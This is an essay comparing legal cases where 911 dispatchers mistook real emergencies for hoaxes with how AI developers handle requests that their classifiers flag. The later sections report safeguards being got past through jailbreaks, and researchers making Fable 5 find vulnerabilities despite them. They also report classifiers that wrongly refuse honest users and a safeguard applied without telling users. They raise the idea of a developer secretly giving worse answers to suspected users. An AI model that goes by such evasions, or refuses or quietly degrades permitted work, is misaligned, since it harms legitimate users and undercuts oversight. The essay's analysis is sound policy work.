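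Early on February 7, 2017, Delaura Norg woke to find her husband Fred making loud noises, his eyes open and glassy. She called 911 at 4:42 a.m. and gave the right address, which was three blocks from a fire station. Within a minute the dispatcher had assigned three crews and given them the address. The dispatcher told Norg that "a lot of people" were on the way and talked her through moving Fred to the floor and starting CPR. By 4:49 all three crews had reported arriving at the scene, but they were at a nursing home that often called for help. They had assumed this call came from there too, and had driven past the Norgs' building to reach it. They got to Fred about 16 minutes after the call began. He had had a heart attack and survived, but his family says lack of oxygen left him with brain damage.

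Although they had not suspected the Norgs of anything, the crews trusted their experience of past calls over what this caller had told them, as a dispatcher does when assuming that a call is a prank.

In *Norg v. City of Seattle*, Justice Yu (2023) wrote for a majority of five that the public duty doctrine did not apply. In her view, it covers only duties that a statute or ordinance places on a government for everyone's benefit, such as the duty to set up a 911 system. The Norgs instead claimed that the city had answered their call, begun to help and done so carelessly. Under judge-made common law, anyone who voluntarily starts to help a person in need must take reasonable care. Patients in Washington had long been able to sue private ambulance companies for negligence, so under the state's rule of equal liability they could sue a city too. The majority distinguished an earlier case in which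 the caller hung up before the dispatcher could answer. It decided only that the city owed a duty, leaving breach, causation and damage to the trial court.

The dissenters thought the city's duty to respond was owed to everyone who dials 911, not to the Norgs in particular. Unlike a private company, which charges for its ambulances, a city funds them from taxes and cannot choose to withhold them. The dissenters accused the majority of building a new rule out of earlier concurring opinions, which judges write to add their own reasons, and predicted "virtually limitless liability". Tax funding explains why a city has to answer calls, but not why its crew may be careless about the address once they have set off. The fear of unlimited claims also seems exaggerated, because only people whom the city has begun to help can use the rule, and they still have to prove that the city was careless and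 that its carelessness harmed them.

The dissenters would have sent the case back so that the Norgs could argue for one of the exceptions to the doctrine, and Delaura Norg had an express promise on tape. *Norg* therefore matters more to callers who get a response but no clear assurance. Yu also stated the duty without the two conditions in section 323. The majority therefore did not need to ask, as a court applying those conditions would, whether the detour left Fred worse off than if nobody had set out, or whether Delaura gave up some other source of help because she trusted the dispatcher.

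### Accepted calls in England

The English equivalent of a special relationship is called an "assumption of responsibility". As Leggatt and Burrows explain it, this arises when someone promises, in words or by conduct, to take care to protect another person, and in most situations that person must also have relied on the promise. The main example is an ambulance case with facts very similar to Laratro's.

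On February 16, 1991, a doctor visited a London woman named Kent who was having an asthma attack. At 4:25 p.m. the doctor phoned for an ambulance to take her to hospital "immediately please", and the ambulance service replied "okay doctor". Kent's husband called at 4:38, and the service told him the crew were well on their way and would be another seven or eight minutes. When the doctor called again at 4:54, the service said the ambulance would be a couple of minutes. It arrived at 5:05, having taken 34 minutes to travel six and a half miles. A crew member falsely recorded the arrival time as 4:47. Kent stopped breathing and suffered brain damage, which she would very probably have avoided if the ambulance had come in a reasonable time. The trial judge awarded her £362,377.

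In *Kent v. Griffiths & Ors*, the Court of Appeal upheld the award (Woolf, 2000). Woolf held that the duty arose when the ambulance service accepted the call. He reasoned that an ambulance crew provides health care to a particular patient, so it resembles a doctor or nurse more than a police officer, who has to protect the public as a whole. An ambulance had been available and no other patient had needed it, so the court was not questioning how the service set its priorities. He added that the result might have been different if the service had been short of vehicles. Nobody objected that the doctor, rather than the patient, had made the first call.

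Fire brigades are harder to hold liable in England. The Court of Appeal held in 1997 that a brigade has no duty to answer a call, and is not liable if its crew misunderstand the message or get lost on the way. A brigade would therefore normally not be liable if its crew drove to the wrong building for a fire, as the Seattle crews did for a heart attack. The Norgs would still have had a good claim in England, because their call was medical and the dispatcher had told them that help was coming.

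The police can also take on a duty by promising the kind of help an ambulance gives. At 6:44 p.m. on January 29, 2012, Sheila Beevers called 999 about her daughter Georgina, who lived near Manchester with two young sons. She said Georgina's partner had told her he was battling to stop Georgina from taking an overdose. Beevers was ill and could not get there. "Let me get some officers on the way first of all," the call handler said. When Beevers said her daughter needed to go to hospital, the handler told her to "leave that with us". Five minutes after the call began, the police lowered its priority. Officers reached the house at 10:19 p.m., found it dark, got no answer and did not go in. The next morning, one of the boys let two officers in, and they found Georgina dead.

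In *Sherratt v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police*, King (2018) upheld a lower court's decision that the police had owed Georgina a duty. The police argued that they had promised her nothing, since they had spoken only to her mother, Beevers. King replied that the handler knew Beevers was calling for a daughter who could not call for herself. Without the handler's assurance, Beevers would have phoned for an ambulance, found someone else to help or tried to get there. King distinguished *Michael* because the handler had given Beevers a much clearer assurance that help would come quickly. He also held that the police could not rely on the general rule against negligence claims over how they investigate and prevent crime. They had agreed to check on one person and get her to hospital if necessary, and he saw no reason she should have fewer rights because her mother had reached the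 police instead of the ambulance service. He did not decide whether the police had been careless or whether a faster response would have saved her.

### Preventing others from helping

Malcolm Tindall never spoke to the police officers who left the icy road, so his widow could not rely on a promise. Her lawyers argued instead that the police had displaced another rescuer. Martin Kendall, the driver in the first crash, had spent ten years gritting roads and realized how dangerous the ice was. He had waved at passing traffic before he phoned the police. After they arrived, he left in an ambulance, assuming they would deal with the ice. He later said he would have kept trying to stop cars if they had not come.

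Leggatt and Burrows agreed that the police can be liable for this kind of interference. They adopted a rule from a textbook by Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw. If A knows, or ought to know, that B needs help and that A's own conduct has discouraged or prevented someone else from giving it, A must take reasonable steps to provide it. No English court had clearly applied the rule before, and McBride and Bagshaw had begun to doubt it in their latest edition. But the judges thought it followed from the ordinary duty not to make matters worse. Sending away a rescuer, like switching off a sprinkler, removes protection that a person would otherwise have had.

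Leggatt and Burrows used the rule to reinterpret earlier cases. In *Kent*, the false arrival times had stopped the family from driving to hospital. In another case, a coastguard had allegedly sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area during a search for a party of canoeists, and four children died. A judge dismissed the resulting claim in 1997, and Leggatt and Burrows said he had been wrong.

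Tindall's widow lost because the police had no reason to know what Kendall was planning. The judges had to assume that he had told the call handler about trying to flag down a van, but an injured man might do that to get help for himself. They wrote that to the officers, "He was a victim, not a rescuer." It would have made no difference if the officers had ordered him into the ambulance, since they still would not have known they were removing a rescuer. Requiring that the police had reason to know is strict, and it seems harsh when the officers had been careless in so many other ways, but without that requirement people could become liable to strangers because of a bystander's private thoughts.

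Kircher would probably have had a much stronger claim under the English rule. The two bystanders told the officer about the abduction and described the car, so he could have foreseen that they would leave the matter to him.

### Refusals and broken promises

A service that refuses to help usually owes the caller no legal duty, but one that promises help and provides it badly may be liable. The New York police refused to protect Linda Riss and were not liable. She would have had a far stronger case if they had promised to protect her and she had gone out relying on that promise. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise dispatchers to promise as little as possible.

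The main defense of this result is that people who hear a clear "no" can look elsewhere. Kent's doctor testified that if she had known the ambulance would take 40 minutes, she would probably have asked the husband to drive. De Long could have left by the front door, and the Cuffys had already packed to leave. In each case the promise caused harm that a refusal would not have. The defense is convincing within limits, and it doesn't require services to keep quiet. A dispatcher who gives an honest estimate of the delay lets the caller make a sensible choice, and creates much less legal risk than one who says "a couple of minutes" without checking.

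Telling the caller that no one is coming is especially important when the dispatcher suspects a hoax, because a caller who was telling the truth can then at least phone a neighbor. The dispatcher in De Long's case called off the search without telling her, so she kept waiting for the officers. Lawyers could make the same criticism of an AI developer that secretly gave worse answers to users it suspected of deception or malice, although section 323 covers only physical harm.

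The defense that callers can seek help elsewhere fails when no other help is available. Freeman (2020), in *The Municipality Did Not Owe a Special Duty to Plaintiff's Decedent*, reports the case of a man who called 911 after his car got stuck in a snowstorm and was found dead in it three days later. A New York appeal court held that the county had owed him no special duty. People threatened with violence also have few alternatives, because the law largely reserves the use of force to the police. Two English academics, Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel, argued in 2016 that the police should therefore owe a duty to anyone they know, or ought to know, to be at special risk. Leggatt and Burrows replied that the court could not accept this without overruling *Michael*, which nobody had asked it to do.

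In *Maldovan*, Troutman expressly left open the case of a child or disabled adult who cannot seek other protection and has no competent relative to seek it for them. Such a person will struggle to prove reliance, because they had no other help to give up. A rule that requires reliance can therefore give the weakest claims to the people who most need the emergency service.

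## What have courts done when a real emergency was taken for a hoax?

In 1997, a man reported a heart attack from a pay phone in Lewis County, Washington, and then hung up. Mary Cummins believed the caller was her husband, Leon, and sued over his death. She lost, partly because the judges thought Leon had been too ill to rely on anyone's promise. Hers is one of a handful of American cases in which staff mistook a genuine caller for a prankster or a threat. Some staff had good grounds for doubt and others had almost none, but this affected the results less than one might expect.

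### A prank call minutes earlier

*Cummins v. Lewis County* (Alexander, 2006) describes why the dispatcher was suspicious of a call for help on December 15, 1997. The pay phone shown on her screen was about five blocks from the E Street address the caller had given, and someone had made a prank call from the same phone a few minutes earlier. She rang the pay phone and got a busy signal, while a colleague rang the house and reached an answering machine. She sent a police officer instead of an ambulance. Near the pay phone he stopped an 11-year-old boy well known to the local police, who said he had made the call. The dispatcher was surprised because she had heard a man's voice, but the officer said the boy had tried to sound "old". He gave the boy a warning, closed the call, and drove to E Street but did not stop at the house. Several hours later Mary Cummins came home and found Leon dead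 on the kitchen floor. The boy then admitted that he had lied.

Six of the nine justices held that the county owed the caller no duty of care, because he had hung up before the dispatcher could speak and she had therefore promised him nothing. Alexander found no direct contact, express assurance or justified reliance, and so no special relationship between the caller and the county. Cummins argued that a 911 system carries an "inherent" assurance of medical help, but Alexander held that an inherent assurance was not an express one. She also argued that ambulance calls differ from police calls because an ambulance crew serves a single patient, much as the English court had reasoned in *Kent v. Griffiths*. Alexander replied that callers are not a special class, since almost anyone may need an ambulance one day. That reasoning fits people who might call in the future, but it applies less obviously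 to a man who has already called and given his address.

His reasoning about reliance is weaker. He thought Leon's heart attack had probably left him unable to leave home, so the call had not led him to give up other help. But the screen had shown the caller at a pay phone five blocks away, and a later check of the system found no fault. Because there had been no trial, the court had to assume that Leon made the call. If he did, he may well have been out of the house minutes earlier.

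Justice Tom Chambers and two colleagues would have held that the county owed Leon ordinary care, whether or not the operator said "some magic words of assurance". Chambers imagined a man with a heart attack who calls a nearby hospital four times. Each time the operator says she will tell the doctor, and the doctor, who is drunk, does nothing. Chambers feared that a court applying the majority's test might find no duty even there. But he agreed that Mary Cummins should lose, because he thought no rational jury could find the county careless after the earlier prank, the two return calls and the boy's confession.

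Chambers is convincing up to the confession. After that, the dispatcher knew that the voice did not fit the confession, and an officer was about to reach the address. Knocking on the door would have taken a minute or two. But the officer worked for the city of Centralia, which the parties had agreed to drop from the final appeal, so the justices ruled only on the county's conduct. The *Norg* majority left *Cummins* in place, so someone in Washington who is too ill or frightened to stay on the line may still have no claim.

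### Children who called for their mothers

FindLaw's invented story of a five-year-old and a disbelieving operator closely resembles the case of Robert Turner in Detroit. Schmitt (2008), in *911 dispatcher found guilty of mishandling call*, reported that Robert, who was five, dialed 911 at 5:59 p.m. on February 20, 2006 and said, "My mom has passed out." The operator, Sharon Nichols, told him, "I'm gonna send the police to your house," but sent nobody. She testified at her trial that she had heard only a mumble, believed the call was a prank, and said this to get him to admit he was playing on the phone. Robert called again at 9:02. A second operator, Terri Sutton, scolded him but requested a police car. According to Guthrie (2012), in *Dispatchers Seek Suit Dismissals in Boy's 9-1-1 Call*, the operators logged both calls as pranks, and the officer went to the apartment to reprimand Robert.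 His mother, Sherrill Turner, who was 46 and had an enlarged heart, was dead on the floor.

In 2008 a jury convicted Nichols of willful neglect of duty, a misdemeanor. The prosecutor said that no American 911 operator had been charged with a crime for mishandling a call before. Nichols lost her job and was sentenced to a year's probation, 100 hours of community service and $450 in fines and costs. The judge dismissed the same charge against Sutton because she had requested a police car, even though she had been rude. The prosecution fits the theory in *South v. Maryland* that the state should punish neglect of a public duty.

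Prosecutors may find it hard to repeat the Nichols conviction. The State Bar of Michigan's *People v. Harper* (2024) summarizes a ruling that an obligation in a sheriff's policy manual does not count as a duty "enjoined by law", which the offense requires. An operator who broke only a call center's own rules might therefore escape conviction. Nichols said she had slept four and a half hours after working a double shift, and her union blamed the city for understaffing, but convicting an operator does not penalize the people who set the shifts.

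Robert's family sued both operators. CBS News' *Ignored 911 Call Sparks $1M Lawsuit* reports that their lawyer, Geoffrey Fieger, said state law prevented him from suing the city. In an earlier case, *Trezzi v City of Detroit*, Michigan judges had held the city immune from a claim that it ran its 911 system negligently. The state's immunity statute, *MCL 691.1407*, also protects individual employees unless they were grossly negligent and that gross negligence was "the proximate cause" of the injury. The family therefore had to prove much more than a careless mistake, and the operators could argue that heart disease had killed Sherrill Turner.

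The trial court and the Michigan Court of Appeals both refused to dismiss the claims. Legal News' *Supreme Court to hear 911 operators' appeal* (2012) reports that the appeal judges considered the operators grossly negligent and saw a real dispute about whether their negligence had caused the death. Their view seems right for Nichols, who did nothing for three hours. It is harsh on Sutton, since the police arrived about five minutes after the second call and Sherrill Turner had apparently died before that call.

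In May 2011 the Michigan Supreme Court agreed to consider the case. It asked the parties to address whether there was any duty to Sherrill Turner, and whether the conduct showed "a substantial lack of concern for whether an injury results", which is how Michigan defines gross negligence (*Estate of Sherrill Turner v. Sherry Nichols*, 2011). In January 2012 one operator settled for what a lawyer called a "nominal" amount, according to *Michigan Supreme Court to weigh into 911 lawsuit* (Carmody, 2012). This was probably Sutton, because the parties agreed later that month to end her appeal (*Estate of Sherrill Turner v. Sherry Nichols*, 2012). On January 25 the court said it was "no longer persuaded" that it should review the questions, and declined to hear Nichols's appeal. The claim against her could then proceed, but no published report seems to give its outcome.

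A New York court would have asked first whether Nichols had made a promise. Taken literally, her words were one, and under that state's rule a son can make contact on his mother's behalf. The family would also have had to show reliance, perhaps by pointing to the three hours Robert waited before calling back. The city's lawyers could have replied that Nichols's words were a threat to a naughty child and that Robert took them that way. The Michigan courts focused instead on how badly the operators had behaved, and they have continued to do so. In 2021 the Court of Appeals let a claim proceed against an operator after 911 calls for a heart attack patient went unanswered, because a jury could find gross negligence, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Estate of Greene v. Choroba* (2021).

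A Kansas county was not liable for a 911 dispatcher's refusal to help a child. Cason Bahr, 13, was riding with his mother when she had a seizure and the car ran off the road into a street sign. He called 911, crying. The dispatcher told him, "That is the worst fake cry I've ever heard," warned him that filing a false report was a crime, and hung up without sending anyone. The call lasted less than a minute. Bahr flagged down a passerby, whose 911 call about 30 seconds later brought help. He was unhurt, so his mother sued the county on his behalf for emotional distress.

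In *Lovitt v. Board of Shawnee County Comm'rs* (2009), Judge McAnany of the Kansas Court of Appeals held that the county owed Bahr no duty, because the dispatcher had promised him nothing and had made it clear that she would not send help. Bahr had not relied on her either, since he had immediately found someone else. McAnany followed *Cummins* in holding that publicity for the 911 system is not a promise to any one caller. He applied the public duty doctrine throughout, although Justice Kilbride of Illinois later listed Kansas among the states that do not follow it.

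The county also claimed immunity, arguing that its dispatchers had discretion to decide which calls were real and which were pranks. The trial judge accepted this argument, but McAnany rejected it because the county had offered no evidence of what its dispatchers were allowed to decide. He thought it reasonable for them to have some discretion, but did not accept that as proof that they had it. Other services that use this defense may face the same problem if they have never written down when a dispatcher may disbelieve a caller.

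### A caller who sounded too calm

Lorraine Hayes of Detroit aroused suspicion by showing too little distress, whereas the Kansas dispatcher thought Bahr was exaggerating his. Hayes's boyfriend shot her in the head and chest on January 12. The year was 2005 according to the ABA Journal's *Shooting Victim Asked if She Was a 'Mental Patient' Can Sue 911*, but 2006 according to the Legal Examiner's *Michigan Supreme Court Permits Lawsuit Against 911 Dispatcher to Continue*. Two judges described the calls at length but gave no date.

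Markman (2009), in *Hayes v. Langford*, explains why the operator, Kimberly Langford, was skeptical. Hayes, the caller, spoke in a flat, measured voice. When Langford asked whether she was male or female, she answered, "I'm a male; I'm a female." She said that the person who had shot her was standing beside her, but that she could not put him on the phone. She also falsely blamed her husband for the shooting. O'Connell (2008), in *Hayes v Langford*, recounts that Hayes had begged her boyfriend to call for help or give her a phone, and had promised not to reveal that he had shot her. The emergency itself therefore caused the evasiveness that made her call seem false.

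Langford tried to check the story by asking more questions, including "Are you a mental patient?" Hayes replied, "My body is numb. I'm getting ready to die." Langford warned her that she would be in trouble if the report was false, but had sent help with the highest priority after a delay of only a few seconds. The police struggled to find the house because the call came from a cell phone that gave no street address and the handwritten house numbers were hard to read. Hayes called her son in Minnesota, who called the Detroit police, and help arrived after 42 minutes. The shooting left her paralyzed.

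Hayes sued Langford for gross negligence and for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The emotional distress claim requires conduct "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and Michigan's immunity statute does not change the older law on intentional wrongs. The trial court dismissed both claims, but in 2008 the Court of Appeals revived the emotional distress claim. In July 2009 the state supreme court voted four to three to let that decision stand, and in October it refused to reconsider (*Hayes v. Langford*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2009). As with Nichols, any later result is hard to trace.

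O'Connell, dissenting in the Court of Appeals, made a strong argument about causation. Hayes's psychiatrist had attributed her trauma to lying helpless while she waited, and Langford had not caused the wait. The psychiatrist had also said little about the obvious alternative, that her boyfriend had shot and paralyzed her. Markman, dissenting in the supreme court, argued that Langford's job required her to protect scarce ambulances from false calls. He suggested that legislators setting penalties for hoaxers should consider the seconds of delay that hoaxes cause genuine callers. His argument about protecting ambulances is a good defense of asking Hayes where she was hurt and who had shot her. It is less persuasive about the "mental patient" question, which was unlikely to establish whether she needed an ambulance, and Langford was sending one anyway.

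### Tones on the line

In July 1986, Jay Shufeldt of San Diego, who was 74 and deaf, called 911 on a text telephone when his wife, Mary Bell, collapsed. The machine sends typed messages over a phone line and makes high-pitched beeps, which are the operator's signal to transfer the call to a similar machine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A 911 Plea That Failed as Wife Died Brings Suit*, a police investigation concluded that the operator did not recognize the beeps, "thought that children were playing with the phone" and hung up twice.

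The family alleged that she then called the number on her screen but hung up again when Shufeldt answered on his machine. They also alleged that she had a text telephone available but never tried to connect him to it, and that she never told her supervisor about the calls. Shufeldt eventually reached his daughter, who could hear, and she got through to 911. Mary Bell, who was 72, had died of chronic lung disease by the time paramedics arrived. Shufeldt believed several hours had passed since his first call, but a police captain said computer records showed a delay of 21 minutes.

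The city, county and state rejected the family's claims, so in 1987 the family sued all three, along with the operator and the telephone company. They could point to a city phone directory that urged deaf people to use 911 in an emergency. That advice was addressed to a much smaller group than the general publicity that failed to create a duty in *Cummins* and *Lovitt*, but it was still not a promise to Shufeldt himself. The outcome of the suit is unclear. The operator's mistake may also have discouraged other deaf people from using 911. The family's lawyer said that many had begun to question whether they would use it, and had gone back to relying on hearing relatives and friends to call for them.

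### Caution notes on addresses

Medics stayed outside William Yurek's home in Seattle because a caution note in the dispatch system warned that someone at the address might be dangerous. According to his family's lawsuit, these notes were a blacklist of people known to be hostile to police and fire crews. But each note was attached to an address, so it stayed there when the tenant it described moved out. Yurek had moved in about two years before he died.

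Fortune's *The family of a 48-year-old father who was wrongly put on a* (2023) reports that the lawsuit alleged medics had instructions to wait for a police escort. As Yurek got worse, his 13-year-old son called 911 again. The dispatcher told him help was on the way, although the medics were already outside. If the dispatcher had said that the medics were waiting and why, the boy could have gone out and told them who lived there. The medics eventually broke protocol and went in without the police, but could not save Yurek.

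Seattle settled the family's claim in 2023, so no court decided whether the city had been negligent. Causation would have been hard to prove. The family's lawyer, Mark Lindquist, said a doctor had put Yurek's chance of survival without the delay at 25%. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant must show that proper care would probably have prevented the death, though some American courts award damages for losing a smaller chance. The family had a much stronger argument on duty after *Norg*, decided earlier that year, because medics had already reached Yurek's door, but the settlement does not establish that this was why the city paid.

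The city also changed its rules so that caution notes expire after 365 days unless staff review and renew them. If a note asks for police help because of alleged violence or threats, staff must verify it after every emergency response to the address. These changes are useful, but a new tenant can move in well within the year, and a check made after a response comes too late for that tenant's first emergency. Lindquist pointed out that notes tied to addresses put renters and people who move often at more risk. While the crew is on its way, asking the caller to say who lives at the address would take little effort and would catch the kind of mistake that delayed help for Yurek.

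A former manager of Seattle's 911 call center had already objected to the blacklist. In August 2023 the city agreed to pay him $162,500 over his claim that it had wrongly punished him for raising this and other problems. Crews need some protection from people who have threatened them. But medics at the door cannot tell whether a note is out of date, so the people who manage the list are responsible for keeping it accurate.

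### What decided the cases

| Case | Reason for suspicion | Check or response | Legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins, Washington | Earlier prank from the same pay phone | Two return calls; officer passed the house | No duty, because no promise |
| Turner, Michigan | Child's call taken for play | None at first; police sent three hours later | Operator convicted; civil claim allowed to proceed |
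| Bahr, Kansas | Crying that sounded fake | None | No duty, because no promise |
| Hayes, Michigan | Flat voice and odd answers | Questions; help sent within seconds | Distress claim allowed to proceed |
| Shufeldt, California | Unfamiliar beeps | Return call, as alleged | Suit filed; outcome unclear |
| Yurek, Washington | Note about an earlier tenant | Medics waited for police | City paid $1.86 million |

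The Lewis County dispatcher had a sound reason for doubt and took several steps to resolve it, while the Shawnee County dispatcher relied only on her opinion of a boy's crying and took none. Both counties won because nobody had promised the caller anything. Langford sent help within seconds but still had to defend a lawsuit, because Michigan law did not protect her if her words were outrageous enough. The Kansas court rejected a similar claim for Bahr, partly because his mother had no expert evidence of his distress.

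Promises, immunity and the degree of fault therefore explain these results better than how well anyone judged the call. Chambers and Markman asked whether the disbelief was reasonable, but Chambers wrote a concurrence and Markman a dissent, so neither opinion set a standard for dispatchers.

These six disputes are not a representative sample. Fieger brought two of them, against operators in the same city, and five of the six involved a death or serious injury. If a dispatcher doubts a caller for a minute and then helps, the caller has little reason to sue, and if a dispatcher correctly ignores a prank, nobody has a claim. The cases therefore cannot show how often dispatchers disbelieve people who are telling the truth, or how often their suspicions are right.

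## What do AI developers do with requests they flag as suspicious?

AI developers have published much more about how they handle doubtful requests than Shawnee County, which could not use one of its defenses because it had no evidence of how much freedom its dispatchers had to disbelieve a caller. The most detailed policies come from Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and mainly concern cybersecurity and biology. Because the companies are describing their own conduct, the policies are good evidence of what they do after flagging a request but weaker evidence of how often the flags are right.

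### Several layers of checks

A developer first trains the model itself to refuse. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes teaching the company's models to turn down requests that would clearly enable cyber abuse while still helping with defensive and educational ones. But users can sometimes get around a refusal with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, and many requests are not clearly harmful. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to repair the code or a criminal who plans to break into someone else's system.

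Developers add classifiers to flag suspicious requests. Anthropic's are separate AI systems that can stop the main model from responding. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can block it, hold it for further checks or pass it to a less capable model. The developer can also restrict an account whose requests are repeatedly flagged. OpenAI uses both automated and human review to enforce its rules, and considers how serious the activity was and whether the user has done it before.

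Some checks happen after the user has an answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to report whether the request was potentially harmful and to give the conversation a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The first two figures measure agreement between two automated systems, so they cannot show how many of the flagged users meant harm.

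Anthropic also keeps Fable users' prompts and the responses they receive for 30 days by default. It says this helps it catch attacks that run across many requests, and find and reduce false positives.

### Delays and suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI began rerouting some cybersecurity requests in February 2026, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. Two months earlier, it had said it might send unsafe requests to "safer or less capable models". It warned that the new monitors could get in the way of developers and security professionals while it was adjusting them.

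With GPT-5.6, a later model, OpenAI added a delay. OpenAI says some users who ask about cybersecurity or biology will see a message that their request needs additional safety checks, which can take extra time. The answer continues if the request passes; otherwise, the user sees "This content can't be shown." Users who don't want to wait may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling the user, and says the message does not by itself mean that the user broke its rules.

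OpenAI pauses to check suspicious requests, which is roughly what Judge Keating wanted from the police who doubted Linda Riss. But the check is automated and requires nothing from the user, so an honest biologist can't explain herself before the decision is made.

The checks can also apply to requests that nobody would find suspicious. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests, OpenAI may check every request from that account to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Someone who analyzed malware in the morning might then wait longer for help with a spreadsheet in the afternoon. OpenAI also planned to link its products, so that activity in Codex, its coding tool, could slow down responses in the same person's ChatGPT account.

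These account checks resemble Seattle's caution notes, except that they end automatically once the account's recent activity no longer looks risky. New flags extend the checks, so a security researcher whose ordinary work keeps triggering the classifier may face them indefinitely.

Businesses can use OpenAI's specialist cybersecurity models through its API, which lets their software send requests to a model. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily revoke a business's access, and its requests then return an error. If the business gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organization may lose access.

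One customer of a small software firm could therefore interrupt the service for all the others. The firm can reduce that risk by supplying identifiers, but its customers can't supply them and may not know whether the firm has.

An organization that thinks OpenAI has suspended it by mistake can ask the support team to restore its access before the seven-day suspension ends. OpenAI sets no deadline for answering, so an appeal could take as long as the suspension. Individual users can click a thumbs-down button, but OpenAI says this does not immediately lift account checks. If OpenAI repeatedly blocks a harmless request, the user can send support the exact message, the time and a short description of the task.

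OpenAI also suggests that users narrow the request, focus on defense or prevention, and leave out technical detail they do not need. This advice is sensible for someone who worded a question badly, but it is equally useful to someone who wants to make an attack look like defense. This is one reason developers do not simply trust a user's stated purpose.

### Fallback at Anthropic

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos only to vetted partners. Anthropic relied on classifiers to keep the model's most dangerous abilities out of public use. The classifiers cover offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware, and biology that could be used for good or harm. They also cover distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model) and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier models, the most advanced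 AI systems.

When a request falls back to an Opus model in one of Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The original request can then trigger the classifier again unless the user edits it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

API customers get automatic fallback only if they set it up. Otherwise, when a request is blocked, Claude stops and returns a reason to their software. Fallback usually leaves an honest user better off than a plain refusal, because Opus can answer many of the questions that Fable isn't allowed to. However, Anthropic charges for some blocked requests.

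At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. That average covers all users and was a poor guide for biologists, because most biology questions did fall back. Some programmers may also have met the classifiers more often than the average suggests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hit a safety refusal in 20.9% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of realistic programming tasks, and that Opus 4.8 then took over for the rest of the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3% overall, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone.

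Anthropic intended many of these false positives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave its cybersecurity classifier a safety margin like the one for biology, and that this margin was wider than in any of its earlier launches. The margin was meant to catch disguised attacks and to limit what attackers gain from minor jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so they gain an attacker very little if the requests at the edge of what it blocks are harmless. As a result, honest users whose questions fall within the margin lose access to the best model.

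Anthropic broadened the cybersecurity classifier further because of events soon after the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12, 2026, the US government responded with export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

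Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company also said that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the classifier interrupts programmers more often and adds very little security, although it did help get the model back into service.

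By contrast, Anthropic made the biology classifier narrower in the August 2026 revision. It rewrote the rules that the classifier learns from to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. Questions about symptoms and lab results now rarely trigger the fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do. Anthropic defended the original breadth by saying that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Most users benefited from the earlier release, but people with biology questions got weaker answers.

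When a file or Claude's memory of earlier conversations triggers a fallback, the user may struggle to find the cause. A lawyer might upload a folder of case documents and ask for a summary, unaware that one of them is a toxicology report. She would see that the model had changed, but might have to work out which document caused the change.

Anthropic still used this system in its newest public model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 in most Claude apps and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5. Opus 5.5, a cheaper alternative to Fable, has similar classifiers. Anthropic promises in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that "all fallbacks are transparent". It also says it is starting to consider "account trust signals", but doesn't explain what they are. Two people who type the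 same question may therefore get different treatment because of their accounts.

### Trusted access

Both companies offer exemptions from some of these safeguards to people who can prove who they are and what they do. For most flagged requests, this is a better remedy than rewording the question, because the developer doubts the person's purpose.

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual applicants must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18 and does not offer the program in every region. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's more powerful Astra keeps its standard safeguards for everyone without Red access. Approved users may still be blocked if a request looks intended for offensive use or is too ambiguous.

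Verification can also go wrong. If an account remains ineligible after the identity check, OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also admitted to a technical error in verification. After correcting it, the company withdrew access from the affected Blue members, apologized and invited them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval, although they had already done everything it asked of them.

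Anthropic runs separate verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it recently expanded both, and that organizations doing beneficial work in either field can apply to use Mythos. The life sciences program is for research organizations, so it doesn't help a patient who wants to understand a toxicology report or a student who isn't affiliated with a laboratory.

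These programs do not help an honest person who needs an answer from an AI model today but has no credential, even if they might be approved next month. Christa Pike's attorney similarly lacked a verification code when one was needed.

### The covert downgrade of June 2026

Anthropic did not tell users when one of Fable 5's original safeguards took effect. The safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier models, such as how to build the computing systems used to train them. Anthropic disclosed it in a short passage of the 319-page system card. The company has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quoted most of it the day after the launch.

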